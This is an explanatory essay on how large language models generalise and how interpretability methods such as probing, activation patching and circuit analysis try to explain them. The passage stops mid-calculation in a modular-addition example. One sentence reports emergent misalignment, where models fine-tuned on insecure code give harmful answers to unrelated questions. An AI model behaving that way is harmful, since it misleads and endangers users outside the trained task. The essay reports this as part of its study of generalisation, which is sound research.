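# How large language models generalise, and whether their mechanisms can be reverse-engineered

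## Inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, a chatbot repeatedly runs the model, picks a likely next entry, and adds it to the text for the next run. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing. Much of what users type does not appear in those collections, but the models often handle it well. Generalisation is a model's performance on inputs that were not in its training data.

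Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes of this behaviour inside the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to taking a compiled program, which only a machine can easily read, and working back to source code that a person can read. The term "reverse-engineering" comes from this comparison. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

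### From a prompt to a prediction

A competent model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. It then looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still commonly study. This version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 768 numbers in each vector, and 12 layers.

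From here on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds something to them. Elhage and colleagues called them the residual stream. If H stands for the residual stream at all positions together, with one column per token, then a layer carries out two steps:

H′ = H + Attn(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

The next layer takes H″ as its own H. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Since the layers only add, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything earlier layers have written. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the final result into contributions from separate components.

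Attn is attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at that position and at each earlier one, then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It adds up the values in proportion to those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and writes it into the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine how much the head copies from each position, while the content it copies comes from the values. In the example, the model reads its prediction off the last position, "in", and information about the Colosseum can reach that position only through attention heads.

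The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the small GPT-2, and a neuron does something quite simple. It has two fixed vectors, k and v. It takes the dot product of k with the incoming residual vector x, passes the result through a nonlinear function f that suppresses negative values, and so obtains one number, m = f(k · x). That number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds m times v to the residual stream, and the output of the whole MLP is the sum over its neurons:

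MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry by taking the dot product u · h of that entry's output vector u and the final residual vector h. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. If the model predicts correctly, "Rome" gets the highest probability.

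Together, the last two steps mean that a neuron directly multiplies a word's probability, before the final division, by e raised to m(u · v). When that exponent is 1, the neuron makes the word about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word it does not affect. Geva and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by this effect for 120 randomly chosen neurons and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 words. One neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Across the sample, the students could fit 37% of the top words to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. So a neuron's output is partly interpretable, though the students could name no pattern for most of the words.

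Current models are far larger and more complicated. The model card *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model of 2026, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Nearly every layer replaces the single MLP with 896 smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of them, plus two that every token shares. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same two-step update as above. They concede that it simplifies frontier systems but note that it fits most of the model families whose designs are public. One exception is Attention Residuals, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), where each layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. The weights depend on the input, so a component's contribution to a later layer depends on them as well as on the component's own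 output.

### How training sets the numbers

The vectors k, v and u, the attention matrices and the table of token vectors are all weights, which are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input, such as m for a neuron or the residual stream.

Training starts from random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its error, called the loss, is −log p. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it one per cent has a loss of 4.6. A separate algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process repeats with more text. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion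 tokens of such training for a model with a trillion parameters. Developers usually then train the text predictor further to turn it into an assistant, making the same kind of small adjustments to the weights but with other objectives.

People choose a language model's architecture, data and loss, but nobody writes a procedure for recalling where the Colosseum is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared language models to a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

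In one case, theory does predict what a model will learn. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which has to predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is approximate a table of how often each token follows each other token, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama". With layers added, an immense number of procedures are compatible with the same loss, and the loss can't be used to identify which one training has found.

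### Experiments on a trained model

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed vector φ whose dot product with an activation vector h, φ · h, measures how strongly the property is present in h. Adding more of φ should also change the model's behaviour accordingly. Candidate directions often come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into parts along many such directions. In one well-known case, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that even when a direction works this way, the model may also represent the concept in other forms.

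A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually describe a mechanism, the causal steps that turn a class of inputs into outputs, as a circuit.

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher records a model's activations on many inputs, labels each input for some property, such as whether a statement is true or a noun is plural, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the information is present at that point in the model. To check that the classifier has not merely memorised its examples, the researcher can retrain it with random labels and see how much worse it does. However, even a successful probe does not show whether any later layer uses the information.

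*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows that a probe can decode information that the model does not seem to need. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model can only predict a closing bracket if it has kept track of the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by about one. These models are tiny, and the task rewards looking up one token, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)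 reports a similar result in a full language model. It examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and finds that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be those that drive the model's answers.

Removing a direction or cutting a link is an ablation. In its most basic form, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and watches what breaks. The method is blunt, because a component in the Colosseum prompt might matter for the landmark, for the English language or for the fact that the sentence concerns a place, and ablation does not tell these apart. Activation patching does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

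1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the value saved from the Louvre run.
3. Measure how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every layer or position of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from that difference. Researchers can study other differences by changing the second prompt. For example, patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language.

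The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour under study and the other does not. If copying an activation from the second run into the first breaks the behaviour, the activation was necessary. If copying it from the first into the second restores the behaviour, the activation was sufficient. The two tests can disagree. When a behaviour requires components A and B together, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. When either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A has no effect because B still produces it. Real models contain such backups, so a null result is weak evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed, making it look much less important than it was. In the bracket models, further interventions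 by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the attention head does use the depth and distance directions to compute where to attend, even though removing them from the residual stream had so little effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted can also lead to different interpretations.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions of this kind to explain how models complete prompts like the Colosseum one. The researchers took about 1,200 factual prompts that a larger GPT-2 completed correctly, and a similar number for a second model, GPT-J. They then blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's words in the middle and upper layers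 cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation ("is in"), cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. From this and other tests they inferred three steps. First, early MLPs add associated facts to the representation of the subject's last token, so that "Iron Man" also encodes "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Second, information about the relation moves to the last position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching fact from the subject, a pattern the researchers saw in roughly 70% of predictions.

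A person can follow that mechanism, but the finding covers only two models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared several model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

### Why full access is not an explanation

Researchers can inspect a language model far more completely than neuroscientists can inspect a brain. Anyone with a copy of the weights can read every one of them, record every activation, and change either at will. With enough time, a person could even do the arithmetic by hand and arrive at "Rome". But that would only be running the model. It would not show which of the billions of steps mattered, or let anyone predict the response to the next prompt without running the model again.

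The individual numbers are also hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, which would change the numbers throughout the model but leave its behaviour exactly the same. The 300th entry of a residual vector therefore has no meaning of its own. Neurons cannot be rotated so freely, because the function f acts on each one separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model represents more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Behaviour that looks like a single skill may also come from several mechanisms. Quanta Magazine reports that some models use different procedures for variants of the same task, for no evident reason, and that some have several separate clusters of components that all do the same job.

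Patching overcomes some of these limits, but each result is established only for the prompts the researcher chose. An experiment on landmarks and cities cannot show whether the same circuit also works for rivers and countries. Researchers disagree about how complete and accurate a description must be to count as an explanation. At a minimum, a person must be able to understand and check it, and it must cover more than the cases used to produce it. The remaining questions are what mechanisms a language model uses to handle inputs that were not in its training data, and whether people can recover those mechanisms in a form they can understand.

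## What generalisation is and why it needs explaining

Developers usually hold back part of their data from training. A model's average loss on the examples it trained on is the training loss. Its average loss on the held-back examples, the test loss, estimates how it will do on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. If ℓ(x) is the model's loss on an example x, and x₁ to xₙ are its training examples, then

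gap = E[ℓ(x)] − (ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ)) / n

where E[ℓ(x)] is the average over everything the source could produce. A small gap alone does not make a model good. One that guesses at random does equally badly on old and new data, so its gap is about zero. Training has to bring the loss down while the gap stays small.

### Kinds of generalisation

The gap concerns only new data from the same source, but researchers also use the word "generalisation" more widely. Four uses matter here:

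- In-distribution generalisation: performance on new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. A model trained on half of a newspaper's archive predicts the words of articles in the other half.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation: performance on inputs that differ in kind from the training data. A model that has read a great deal of Python, and almost nothing in the obscure programming language Befunge-98, writes a working Befunge-98 program.
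- Compositional generalisation: performance on known parts in new combinations. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and then translates English into German without having seen the two paired.
- The spread of a fine-tuned behaviour: a change that further training on a narrow dataset causes in situations the dataset did not cover. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, have gone on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

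These overlap, since the English–German task is compositional and also out-of-distribution, because no training example has that form. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) list "systematic generalisation" separately in *Position*, and use it to mean combining rules rather than the parts of a phrase. If Nat is Betty's granddaughter, Greg is Nat's brother and Flo is Greg's sister, a model that generalises systematically infers that Flo is Betty's granddaughter too.

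Only someone who knows a model's training data can say exactly what is in-distribution and what is out-of-distribution. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so Sharma and Chopra (2026) say in *EsoLang-Bench* that any claim about what lies outside it has to rest on public proxies. They use the number of GitHub repositories tagged with a programming language's name, which is 684,596 for Python and 86 for Befunge-98.

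### Why capacity did not explain the gap

The classical explanation of a small gap relies on capacity, roughly the variety of patterns that a class of models can fit. For example, if a straight line passes close to a hundred data points, it will probably pass close to the next one, because few sets of a hundred points lie near any straight line. A curve with a hundred adjustable numbers can pass through any hundred points, so its fit to them is no evidence that it will pass close to the next one.

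One measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. Flip a coin for each training input xᵢ to give it a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Then search the class H for the model h whose outputs agree best with these labels. The average agreement over many rounds of coin flips is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n ]

R(H) is near 0 for a class that cannot fit noise and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. Learning theory guarantees that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a multiple of R(H) plus a term that shrinks as n grows. When R(H) is close to 1, this guarantee is true but useless, because the limit it sets on the error rate is above 100%.

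Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tried the coin-flip test on real networks. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image classifiers on the result without changing any settings. The networks had between one and two million parameters. These are the results without any of the usual measures against memorisation:

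| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer MLP | 100% | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, number of parameters and training algorithm were the same in both cases, so those three things alone cannot explain the difference. The networks also fitted labels attached to images of random pixels. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset with a thousand classes, a bigger Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

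These results mean that R(H) is about 1. They also rule out an explanation based on VC dimension, an older measure that counts how many points a class can label in every possible way. A third approach, uniform stability, measures how much replacing a single training example could change the trained model. It depends on the training algorithm and not on the labels, so it is the same for both columns of the table.

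Another possible explanation was regularisation, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of each image. Switching off both of these techniques lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%, so they help generalisation but are not its main cause. AlexNet was the one exception to the general pattern, as it failed to fit the random labels when large weights were penalised.

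Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels and found a training error near zero. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore rejects the proposal that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network could represent, and that theorists should measure the capacity of that subset. A network limited to such a subset would have a high training error on random labels.

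The remaining explanations depend on the data as well as the network. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share corrupted, while training error stayed at zero. The networks were learning whatever real pattern remained and memorising the rest. It is less clear why training should favour the real pattern. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, the standard training algorithm settles on a solution with small weights, which acts like built-in regularisation. They added that this does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

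### What the loss does not determine

The random-label experiments concern models that fit their training data perfectly and may or may not do well on test data. Reizinger and colleagues note that large language models train on so much text that both their training loss and their test loss are usually low. They argue that many language models with the same test loss differ in what they do outside the training distribution, just as many networks with the same training loss differ in test loss.

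The reason lies in how the loss weights different texts. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training distribution, and q(x) the probability a model gives it. The expected loss is a constant, which reflects how unpredictable the text is in itself, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts, each weighted by p(x), so a text that never occurs adds nothing, whatever probability the model gives it.

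Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny artificial language whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string follows two rules: a and b occur equally often, and a never comes after b. Given the prompt aa, a trained model can write bb and stop. The prompt abaa already breaks the ordering rule, so no training string begins this way and its probability is zero. The model still computes probabilities for the next letter and continues the string. One model might add bb, making abaabb, which has three of each letter and so keeps the counting rule. Another might add a single b and break that rule too. Both models can have a perfect loss on the training and test strings.

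Keeping the counting rule when the ordering rule is already broken is what the researchers call rule extrapolation. A follow-up, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), treats it as a form of compositional generalisation, since the language combines two rules and the prompt pulls them apart. (With the prompt bbaab, the model would have to add one a.)

Reizinger and colleagues trained a five-layer transformer on every string of the language up to 256 letters long, then gave it eight-letter prompts. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a grammatical string. On the others, the model kept the counting rule 43.7% of the time on average, compared with 0% before training. The team then trained two more versions with an added objective. One also learned to complete ungrammatical prompts with unequal counts, and the other with equal counts. The first kept the counting rule 0% of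 the time and the second 83%, even though their losses on valid strings were close to the original model's 0.0215. *Position* reports losses of 0.0223 for the first and 0.0199 for the second.

The experiment shows that someone who saw only the three losses could not tell those two models apart. It does not show that ordinary training could produce either extreme, because the researchers pushed the models towards opposite behaviours. Even with ordinary training, though, the share of prompts on which the model kept the rule ranged from 34% to 63% over 20 runs from different random starting points.

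A fair objection is that real text is messier than this language. It contains all sorts of odd strings, and a model gives every string at least some probability, so prompts with a probability of exactly zero hardly matter. Reizinger and colleagues answer with a proof about in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might pair Gandhi with "Indian" and Jefferson with "American", then give another name. The proof uses an idealised kind of training text and goes as follows:

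1. Start with a model p that matches the training text exactly and answers correctly whenever the prompt contains enough examples.
2. Build a second model q that copies p everywhere except on prompts in this format. There, it takes probability from the best answer and gives it to the runner-up until the runner-up is slightly ahead. Now q gives the wrong answer every time.
3. The KL divergence between them is at most about 0.7 times the probability that a text has this format at all.
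4. That probability is no more than cⁿ, where n is the number of examples in the prompt and c is some number below 1. If c were one half, twenty examples would bring the difference in loss below one millionth.

So a model can come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still lack an ability that users value. The proof shows that q exists but gives no reason to expect training to find it, and large language models do learn in context. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others with the same loss, and it comes from the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the loss cannot be the cause. In rare cases a single training run moves from one kind of solution to another, as in grokking, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect.

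Two models with the same loss can also respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer inside a larger one without changing its behaviour. Training the larger architecture in the ordinary way produced a different solution with the same pre-training loss, but after fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy differed by 10%.

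### The argument for research on generalisation

Results like these support an argument that people who build intelligent systems need an account of how they generalise. It runs as follows:

1. A system in use meets inputs unlike its training data.
2. Its training loss and test scores do not determine what it does with those inputs.
3. Trying it out shows its behaviour only on the inputs someone tries.
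4. So anyone who needs to know in advance how it will behave on other inputs needs an account of what it has learned.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but still made baffling mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

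Sutskever's explanation is that companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) partly to do well on public tests, and that the resulting skill does not carry over to other work. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, will probably have the better career. He also pointed out that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make.

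Sutskever concluded that the field had to return to research after some years of relying on scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. These are an experienced researcher's judgements, supported by an analogy and an anecdote. They are also reasons to look for training methods that generalise better, which is a different project from working out what existing models have learned.

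François Chollet comes close to defining intelligence as generalisation. According to Sharma and Chopra, his ARC-AGI test, introduced in 2019, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, using abstract puzzles outside its training distribution. High accuracy on familiar tasks counts for little by this standard, because it may only reflect a lot of practice. If Chollet is right, generalisation is most of intelligence, and nobody can build an intelligent system without working on it.

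Keller and Eisenmann (2026), who approach the subject from cognitive science, add in *Understanding Large Language Models* that people fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, data and architecture alone.

### How unfamiliar the inputs really are

It is hard to deny that systems meet unfamiliar inputs, but how much this matters depends on how often they do and how badly they then fail. EsoLang-Bench measures an extreme case. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in Python, in JavaScript and in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as curiosities. Programs in Whitespace consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, while programs in Shakespeare take the form of dialogue in a play. Any computation possible in Python is also possible in all five esoteric languages.

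The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, a score GPT-5.4 reached when it could run its program, read the errors and try again up to five times. No model solved anything in Whitespace. The prompts included full documentation for the language, and adding three worked examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. With or without the examples, the models solved only problems from the easiest level, such as adding two numbers, and none from the next level, such as shifting each letter of a message along the alphabet.

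This is a large drop, but the languages are awkward by design as well as unfamiliar, and Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the two sources of difficulty compound each other. An experienced Python programmer with a Befunge manual would struggle too. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A fairer comparison would use a language that is new to the models but easy to use. The closest example Sharma and Chopra cite is an earlier study of Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. In that study, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because the models could draw on what they knew of Python.

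A developer could also add the missing cases to the training data, a strategy that has been successful. Pre-training on nearly everything available makes familiar many situations that would be new to a smaller model. Patel raised the possibility in the interview that companies could also widen the range of tasks used in reinforcement learning. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages because nobody has a commercial reason to train on them, so few customers will notice the failure. But the strategy only covers cases that someone foresees or that turn up in the data by chance.

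Composition extends the reach of familiar data further. Models now commonly write out intermediate steps before answering, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go when the whole task is new but each step is familiar. If the task takes T steps of k tokens each, then

expected loss on the task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

where Lᵢ is the expected loss on step i and B is the largest loss possible on a single token. The model never needs an example of the complete task. It needs to be good at every step, and the possible error grows with the number of steps. Under their assumptions the factor in front is more than 2k, or over 20 for steps of ten tokens, so the formula is more useful for showing how errors add up than for forecasting them. In their experiments, models trained to write out steps handled longer chains than any in training, and models trained without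 steps did not.

The result makes novelty less of a problem than it first appears. But when the steps come from a different distribution, Liang and colleagues have to add a term for the mismatch, and the size of that term is again a question about out-of-distribution generalisation.

### What test scores establish

Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, so the practical question is whether a good score on the sample is good evidence about the rest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question several times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model got credit for a group only if it was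 right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the figures do not describe easy questions in general. 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so the overall figure may understate how consistent text-only models are.

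Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that a single-try score does not show what a model can do reliably. A model that answers one version of a question correctly and a near-identical version incorrectly has not learned exactly the procedure that its correct answer suggests, though the test cannot show what it learned instead.

Keller and Eisenmann review an older dispute in which the same problem led researchers to opposite conclusions. In a classic psychological test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the subject has to say what that person believes is inside. GPT-4 did as well as people on tests of this type. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the change in belief. He took this as a reason to doubt that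 the models track beliefs at all. Other researchers later found that many of the errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that those errors came from gaps in knowledge about bags. Both sides could see the models' answers but disagreed about what produced them, and each new test settled only part of the question.

### Checking the output instead

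One could also object more directly that developers don't need an account of what a model has learned, because they have done very well without one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want such a theory, but they concede that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in developers' daily work. They compare this to steam engines, which engineers built before anyone understood thermodynamics.

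The most striking evidence for this objection comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them satisfy it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%. On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026)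 rebuilt the computer-readable proof, ran it through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The solution to an open problem cannot have been in the training data, so these results are strong evidence against the view that models only repeat that data. They also count against a broad reading of Sutskever's remark from a year earlier, but they are compatible with his narrower complaint that models need far more data than people and then fail in ways people would not.

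A computer can check a proof, however, so nobody had to know how Claude found the operator or predict whether it would succeed. Claude could fail any number of times without much harm, because a checker would reject the failures. Much of what people want from AI has no such checker. A patient who asks a model about a symptom cannot easily verify the answer, and a company that lets a model act on its behalf may not find out about a mistake until later. In those cases someone has to trust the next output based on earlier ones, which is the situation the argument for an account of generalisation is about. The need for such an account is therefore real, but it is strongest where answers are hard to check, and it does not follow that AI development will stall without one.

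### A theory without circuits

An account of what a model has learned need not describe its individual circuits. Simon and his thirteen co-authors argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already forming at a coarser level, and they call it learning mechanics. It would describe how training proceeds and predict aggregate quantities, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In their view the obstacle is the complexity of training, not any lack of access. They point to five bodies of work:

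- simplified networks in which learning can be solved exactly, such as networks without nonlinear functions
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that are easier to analyse than real ones
- simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data
- theories of training settings, which let developers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one
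- patterns that recur across different architectures and tasks

Developers already use the scaling laws and the transferable settings to plan expensive training runs, which gives the thesis some practical support. It is still a forecast of where several partial results will lead. Simon and colleagues also say that the theory should not try to describe everything, just as a map would be useless if it showed the world in full detail.

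To meet the need, a theory of this sort would have to predict more than the loss, because Reizinger and colleagues' three models had nearly the same loss but kept the counting rule on very different shares of the ungrammatical prompts. A theory of training might do this by predicting which of the many equal-loss solutions training will reach. *Position* cites evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions before more complicated ones, and to favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. If someone could state such tendencies precisely enough, they might derive the 43.7% without looking inside a network. Reizinger and colleagues do not attempt this, and they write that it is unclear which inductive biases help with natural language.

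Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, and compare them to physics and biology. Both seem necessary to explain the results from the small transformers. A theory of averages could in principle explain why the typical run keeps the counting rule somewhat less than half the time. Researchers would have to look at what each network had learned to explain why one run kept it 34% of the time and another 63%, even though both used the same data, architecture and training algorithm.

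## From memorised answers to a rule: a small network learns modular addition

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining how a network generalises in the case of a small transformer that does modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. A network can learn the task by memorising a table of answers or by finding a rule, and in some conditions it memorises first and finds the rule later.

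### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this type. Each table lists the result of one operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, for every pair of numbers. The network trained on part of the table and then had to fill in the rest, which the researchers compare to solving a Sudoku. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 12 comes after 11.

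In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the division table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

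The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large share, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, but the delay grows quickly as the share shrinks. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the network had 25% to 30% of the entries, removing another 1% lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. On some operations, the network never generalised within the time allowed. For example, it only memorised x³ + xy² + y with modulus 97, even when it had 95% of the table.

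### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained to compute a + b modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

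The network places the numbers on a circle. It represents a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, says how often the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Since 113 would land on the same point as 0, the circle takes care of the remainder. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The token table turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these numbers together and combine the products, which gives the position of the sum:
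   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
   Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them as weights.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for c.

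A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the remainder of a + b.

Modulus 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 5 and b = 4, so that the answer should be 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, from the next. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. Step 2 gives

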